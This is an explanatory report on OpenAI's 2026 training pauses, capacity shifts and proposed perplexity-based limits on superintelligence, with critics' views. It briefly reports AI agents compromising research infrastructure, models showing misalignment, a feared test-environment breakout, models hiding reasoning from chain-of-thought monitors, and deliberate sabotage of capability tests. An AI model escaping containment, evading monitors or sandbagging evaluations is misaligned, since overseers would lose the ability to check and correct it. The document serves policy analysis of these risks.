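That summer, Altman also told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In late August, ahead of OpenAI's planned stock market listing, he discussed the slowdown with *Time* magazine. ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) reported that he acknowledged "some missteps as a company" and put AI safety above momentum. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), published the day OpenAI released Astra, reported that he suspected the company would from then on be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". He was predicting what would hold OpenAI back and did not set a limit.

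OpenAI has made firmer promises about its own systems. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". On the same day, OpenAI promised to slow or stop developing or deploying any system that it found it could not sufficiently safeguard. Neither promise depends on what rivals do, but OpenAI decides when each one applies.

OpenAI can't slow the whole field alone. Governments would have to make safety bars mandatory, and Pachocki wanted them to make international coordination a top priority. OpenAI also wants developers to be required to publicly track their progress towards RSI, and plans to keep reporting its own in the meantime. On September 21, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed complementary national and international standards, common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents, with the United States in the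 lead.

None of OpenAI's promises about its own conduct clearly requires it to slow down if a new system passes its safety tests and stays below the Critical level, but speeds up research so much that governments cannot keep up. Altman had argued in 2023, however, that society might need extra time even if alignment did not. OpenAI came closest to such a promise in September, when it wrote that its reasons for automating research "do not mean that rapid RSI is necessarily an outcome we should pursue". It added that the decision whether to proceed must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices", but did not explain how such a choice would bind the company.

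### The pauses of summer 2026

By then OpenAI had already paused some of its work because of both the breach involving Hugging Face and test results suggesting that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking.

| Start | Cause | What OpenAI paused | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 20 | OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure | A service used to run code in training, and, for two weeks, reinforcement learning (RL) on its latest models intended for release | The service returned with tighter restrictions. Some research resumed under new controls and some stayed paused |
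| August 7 | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity | Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements | Work resumed as it met the requirements, with priority for safety and alignment. Many workloads were still paused on August 18 |
| No date given; on hold by August 18 | OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment and a safer training environment | Its largest planned RL run | The run restarted on August 28 |
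| No date given; in force on September 1 | OpenAI linked these holds to the same tightening of safeguards | Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on September 1 |

The hold on the largest run lasted less than six weeks if it began with the July restrictions. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model's hacking ability. It reported pausing reinforcement learning and some research that ran code or used tools, but did not mention a pause in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

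Some of the new safeguards will keep slowing work after the pauses. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers. When the monitoring system sends its most urgent kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

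The August pause was also the first real test of the framework's Critical level. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, for cybersecurity as for self-improvement. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a narrower pause. The company introduced stricter controls and paused only the Astra work that fell short of them. On September 1 it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

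OpenAI can reconcile this with the framework, since the duty to halt ends once it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI wrote the missing standard within weeks and then judged its own compliance. It promised to revise the framework on August 18 and released Astra about two weeks later. If it handled self-improvement the same way, "halt further development" could mean a partial pause of a few weeks before fully automated research continued.

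### Where the computing capacity went

Pausing one model may do little to slow a company down, as OpenAI's shift of capacity away from Astra in August shows. Capacity for Astra-class models fell 59.2% after August 7, but capacity for other classes rose 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. OpenAI described total capacity as largely unchanged, and these percentages imply that it fell by about 2%.

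Let *A* be the capacity assigned to Astra-class models before the restrictions, and *B* the capacity assigned to all the others. The gain of 0.172*B* made up for 85% of the loss of 0.592*A*:

0.172*B* ≈ 0.85 × 0.592*A*, so *B* ≈ 2.9*A*

Astra-class models therefore had about a quarter of the total of 3.9*A*. Their loss that was not offset was 0.15 × 0.592*A*, or about 0.09*A*, which is roughly 2% of the total.

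The figures cover one week and only the RL workloads that OpenAI analysed. They also leave out the earlier sharp drop in RL computing in July, when the restrictions applied more widely. But they are consistent with what researchers told OpenAI about finding other uses for capacity they could no longer use for restricted work. The Next Web called the result a measurement of what a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wanted it to work.

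Whether the restrictions worked depends on their purpose. If the danger is that Astra might break out of its test environment, moving research to weaker models reduces that danger, even if every chip stays in use. If the aim is to slow progress towards RSI, the effect depends on how much the other research helps the next frontier model. If an hour of computing on another model contributes half as much as an hour on Astra, the restrictions would have cut that week's contribution to frontier progress by about 14%. The cut would be 2% if the other work was just as useful, and 59% if it was useless.

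OpenAI has not published anything that would settle which is closest. The work done instead could have included better training methods that carry over to Astra's successors, or safety research that makes those successors easier to control. To slow the whole company, a pause would have to limit total computing for capability research, and inspectors would need to see how the freed chips were used. OpenAI wrote that discussions about the pace of AI should cover how best to use computing capacity that falls under new controls.

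### Critics inside and outside the company

Some critics thought OpenAI had recognised the danger too late. After the July breach, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if the incident did not reach the Critical threshold, OpenAI needed to explain much more about "how this threshold works". Fortune also reported that the threshold might require a more severe kind of vulnerability, such as one that gives deep control of an operating system. On August 7, OpenAI confirmed that it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models no higher than High, and that Astra had played no part in the breach. It restated the definition of Critical but did not explain why the breach did not meet it.

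Axios compared OpenAI's response with Anthropic's. Both companies were releasing some models more slowly or to selected partners first, and OpenAI had paused some work, but neither was stopping. Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make such a pause necessary. But a lab that trusts its guardrails too much would make the same argument, which is why Pachocki wanted outsiders to enforce common standards.

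The *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which checked for catastrophic risks, and OpenAI replied that the team remained, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The dispute matters for any future slowdown because OpenAI's promises to halt depend on somebody recognising that a model has become too dangerous.

By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. The summer's pauses support the claim about slowing down, but they are weaker evidence about the culture because they followed a breach and an alarming test result. Culture matters most when an employee has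 to raise a concern before anything has gone wrong.

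## How would the limits that OpenAI proposed in November 2026 work?

In September 2026, Pachocki asked for shared safety bars but did not explain how to measure whether a lab had reached one. On November 22, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggested using log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman included this measure in a wider proposal to limit how smart superintelligence may become.

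### What log-perplexity measures

A language model reads a text token by token and, at each point, gives every possible next token a probability. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to turn these probabilities into a score by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results over the whole text. The table uses made-up probabilities for Raschka's example sentence, "I really like chocolate", and counts each word as one token.

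| Text so far | Next word | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| I really | like | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| **Average (log-perplexity)** | | | **0.77** |

A perfect predictor would give each correct word a probability of 1 and score 0. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply. If the model had given "chocolate" a probability of only 1%, the average would have risen to 2.23.

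Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average, or about 2.2 here. The model's predictions are roughly as uncertain as a choice between 2.2 equally likely words. The unit is nats per token because the logarithm is natural. OpenAI's scores are almost certainly in nats too, because Pachocki equates log-perplexity with cross-entropy loss, which developers normally compute with natural logarithms. In bits, each score would be about 1.44 times as large.

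### The scores and the proposal

Pachocki thinks this simple number matters because he sees modern AI as mostly the training of a very good predictor. A predictor is also a compressor, since guessing what comes next in a text makes it possible to store the text in fewer bits. In his view, the other methods, such as reinforcement learning, make use of intelligence that pretraining has already produced.

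He published scores for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The scores were measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, after pretraining and before any later training. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), a summary on the Chinese news site DoNews, matches the scores with abilities.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
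| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Effective step-by-step reasoning, which led to OpenAI's later reasoning models |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to one long-open mathematical problem after another |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

The last row is an extrapolation. Pachocki wrote, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and added that labs may not be testing for them today. The earlier rows don't help much in predicting them, because people matched abilities to scores only afterwards. As the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear where on the scale.

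Pachocki also gave a reason to act soon. AI already contributes ideas for better pretraining algorithms, and he thought this could lead to many advances in quick succession as early as 2027, even without full recursive self-improvement. He doubted that alignment and monitoring would keep up.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the paragraph containing the proposal. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and to commit not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. The industry would set a first limit and a stated condition for passing it, then set further limits in the same way. He also wanted shared norms for evaluating such models, and for attacking the safety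 arguments made for them, to be in place by the time anyone first uses the models.

### How soon a limit could matter

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data, which cover 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. METR left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit.

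If a lab is at 0.76 and the first limit is 0.70, the lab would reach the limit in 0.06 / 0.156 = 0.38 years (under five months) at the new rate, or 0.06 / 0.022 = 2.7 years at the old rate. The industry would therefore have either a few months or a few years to agree on the rule and build the monitoring tools it requires.

Neither rate is a reliable guide. The old rate averages over uneven progress, since log-perplexity dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and then hardly changed until GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The new rate is based on less than a year of data. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that much of the change in rate came from OpenAI catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. Brockman had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining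 problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and then used computing capacity that was already available.

If gw is right, a longer average may be more informative. Log-perplexity fell by 0.15 in the roughly three and a half years from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the score of 0.76 in 2026, or 0.043 a year. At that rate, it would reach 0.70 in about 1.4 years. Catch-up and AI-assisted research could both be contributing to the decline, and AI-assisted research could become the main cause as the backlog runs out.

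Two broader indexes of AI capability, ECI and MCI, have not shown the same break from trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). In a lightly reviewed note in December, METR researchers hypothesized that the gap arises because models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens. Until the gap is better understood, it is hard to know how much extra danger a fall of 0.06 represents.

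### A threshold instead of a yearly rate

The limits that OpenAI proposed in November 2026 are thresholds. Labs may go as fast as they like until they reach a threshold, and then have to wait until the safety milestone is met, however long that takes. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders had instead suggested capping how much capability could grow each year. A yearly cap would slow every lab immediately, but it would also let them keep advancing at the permitted rate even if safety research had stalled.

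Thresholds therefore work better when progress accelerates. If automated research makes progress seven times faster, labs reach the threshold sooner, but they still can't pass it without the safeguards. Their weakness is that capabilities could jump when a threshold lifts. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, pointed out that labs would keep accumulating better algorithms while they waited. They would accumulate chips too, so a lab allowed to go below 0.70 might reach the next limit almost immediately. Stein-Perlman added that if another country stole the algorithms, the pacing would probably end. Closely spaced limits would make the jumps smaller. With a limit at every 0.02, a lab starting at 0.76 would have to show its safeguards at 0.74 and again at 0.72 before it got to 0.70.

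Log-perplexity has two practical advantages as a basis for limits. Developers can track it during pretraining and stop a run as it approaches the limit, whereas most benchmarks need a finished model. It also falls whether a lab uses more compute or better methods, so a limit on it covers the gains in algorithmic efficiency that a limit on compute misses. Tenobrus of METR made this second point, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Cotra also called perplexity a natural metric to track and to build limits around.

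### Limits "relative to people"

On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* made the thresholds part of a broader argument. Altman and Brockman thought it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. They asked every frontier lab to make the same commitment.

*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes two principles that OpenAI proposed. The first is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that labs should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

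The first principle is the more unusual one, because it would restrict even an AI whose goals exactly match people's. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman as writing, "Something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If an aligned system recommended an economic policy for reasons no person could follow, people could still accept or reject it, but they would have no basis for choosing.

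Even if a perfectly aligned AI would care about human control and would hold back or explain itself, people would have to know that it was perfectly aligned. That becomes harder to check as the AI gets further beyond their understanding.

Perplexity fits the second principle better than the first. It measures how well a model predicts a text, so a score of 0.70 doesn't show how far the model is above or below a person. A human baseline wouldn't help much, because a good programmer isn't necessarily good at assigning probabilities to the next token of a file. To apply a limit relative to people, labs would need other tests that both people and models can take. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman nevertheless called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ".

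They wanted the first threshold to depend on monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. Earlier that month, OpenAI had published evidence for this choice in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), which examined two warning signs: how well a model can reason without writing its reasoning down, and how well it can control what it writes. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers called both signs imperfect, but concluded that monitoring through written reasoning will get harder as models become more intelligent.

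This gives a perplexity limit a clearer purpose because it links the number to the failure that the limit should prevent. But a lab could stay at 0.71 and still make its model harder to monitor by training it with reinforcement learning, so the limit would also need a direct test of monitorability.

Altman and Brockman did not set the first number, name an inspector or propose a penalty. They left it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. They said the rules should be shared because a cautious lab otherwise falls behind. As an example, they said a September pause in OpenAI's own training and testing had "a real competitive cost".

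Downes dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That fairly describes its immediate effect, since no lab has to change anything until someone picks a number, but it is too harsh on the design. A limit that moves can still constrain a lab, as long as someone other than the lab decides when the condition for moving it has been met. Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 is the closest thing to a candidate number, but he offered it as a forecast of new abilities, not as the first limit.

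### Can labs compare their scores?

The most immediate objection, which O’Shei (2026) raises in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, is that two equally able models can have very different scores if they use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Davidmanheim gave the commercially important example of Anthropic, whose models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Each token is therefore easier to predict, so Anthropic would appear much closer to any fixed limit.

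Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, quickly replied that the company was not making a specific proposal and that adjusting for this isn't hard. They are right about the tokenizers. Suppose one lab's tokenizer splits a 1,000-character text into 250 tokens and its model has a loss of 0.80 nats per token, while another lab's tokenizer splits the same text into 320 tokens and its model has a loss of 0.625. A limit of 0.70 nats per token would stop only the second lab. But both models have a total loss of 200 nats, or 0.2 per character, so a limit per character would apply equally to both.

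The same adjustment may affect OpenAI's own chart. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into fewer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and the later models look worse than they are. That would make the trend before 2026 look flatter and METR's factor of seven somewhat too large. The tokenizer change would not by itself produce a sharp fall among models that all use the newer tokenizer.

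Choosing the test data is harder. OpenAI used its own code, which rivals can't see. A model trained on more code will also do better on code without necessarily improving at anything else, and Raschka says labs adjust the share of code in the training mix. A common limit would have to be measured on varied text that no lab has trained on, which an outside body would probably have to keep secret.

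OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz thought possible but unlikely. Since every model is tested on the same text, an unusually easy sample would lower all the scores together without changing the trend. A small sample could distort the trend if it happened to contain the kind of code that recent models have learned especially well. Testing the same 13 models on several other texts would largely settle whether the curve's shape depends on the sample.

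### What the measure misses

Perplexity measured after pretraining does not reflect anything a lab does to a model afterwards. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026) stresses that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but thought a complete system of pacing would have to make up for the drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

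The omission is large, judging by OpenAI's own history. Mowshowitz observed that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. An industry-wide limit slightly below GPT-4's score, adopted in 2023, would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

Pachocki replied that later methods draw out abilities a model gained in pretraining. He conceded that reasoning in writing greatly improves a model's results without lowering its perplexity, and his phrase "and other measurements" could include tests of the finished system. Those tests would solve the problem only if their results alone could stop a lab. If they are considered only after a model fails on perplexity, labs can put their effort into reinforcement learning and continue as before.

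*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the more accurate of two models does not always have the better perplexity, because the score also depends on how confident each model is. Suppose one model always ranks the correct token first but gives it a probability of only 0.4. Its log-perplexity is 0.92. A second model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 four times out of five and 0.1 the fifth time, when it ranks a wrong token first. Its log-perplexity is 0.54, which is much better, even though it is right less often. Such differences probably matter less over a large and varied text, but they make a hard limit at the second decimal place look more precise than it is.

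Pachocki himself raised another difficulty. Part of any text is unpredictable, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.30, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 13% of the avoidable error. If it were 0.60, the same step would remove 38%. Near the floor, small reductions could bring large gains in ability, so if the limits are evenly spaced, each might be more dangerous to pass than the one before.

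### Could a lab game it?

Stein-Perlman thought a lab could easily raise its model's measured perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about. The simplest way is to make the model less confident in all its predictions. Its first choice for each token stays the same, so it remains about as useful, but its perplexity rises and it appears to be further from the limit. An inspector who can run the model could undo this by adjusting its confidence until perplexity is as low as possible. A lab that trains its model to do badly on one particular kind of text would be harder to catch, unless the test data are secret and varied.

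Davidmanheim replied that pretraining perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, though he agreed that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial. A lab could also sabotage many safety tests, for example by training a model to fail a dangerous-capability test. O'Shei would replace perplexity with tests of what agents do in isolated environments, such as whether they stay within their permissions. Those tests are closer to the danger, but they come later, when the model already exists and might escape or be stolen.

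Stein-Perlman's larger complaint was that limits on models leave AI research itself unrestricted. He preferred caps on compute or, failing that, enforced delays before deployment. He also doubted that anyone would soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume after a limit. If he is right, reaching the first threshold would lead to a long halt, and labs would press hard for a weaker milestone. Davidmanheim wanted to start by halting all training until developers had agreed on rules.

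### Anthropic's waiting period

On the same day as Altman and Brockman, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a waiting period instead of a limit on intelligence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposed stopping AI development but wanted a law to slow it, with required risk assessments and audits, evaluators working inside the labs, and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". A lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. A waiting period doesn't require measuring intelligence, so it avoids the disputes over tokenizers and test data, and it restricts use inside a lab, where RSI would happen. If a lab could produce a new generation every four weeks, a 14-day wait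 before each would lengthen the cycle to six weeks, and a 90-day wait to almost four months, although the lab could keep using its older models in the meantime. But a waiting period ends on schedule even if nobody has learned how to monitor the new model. OpenAI's thresholds are meant to cover that case.
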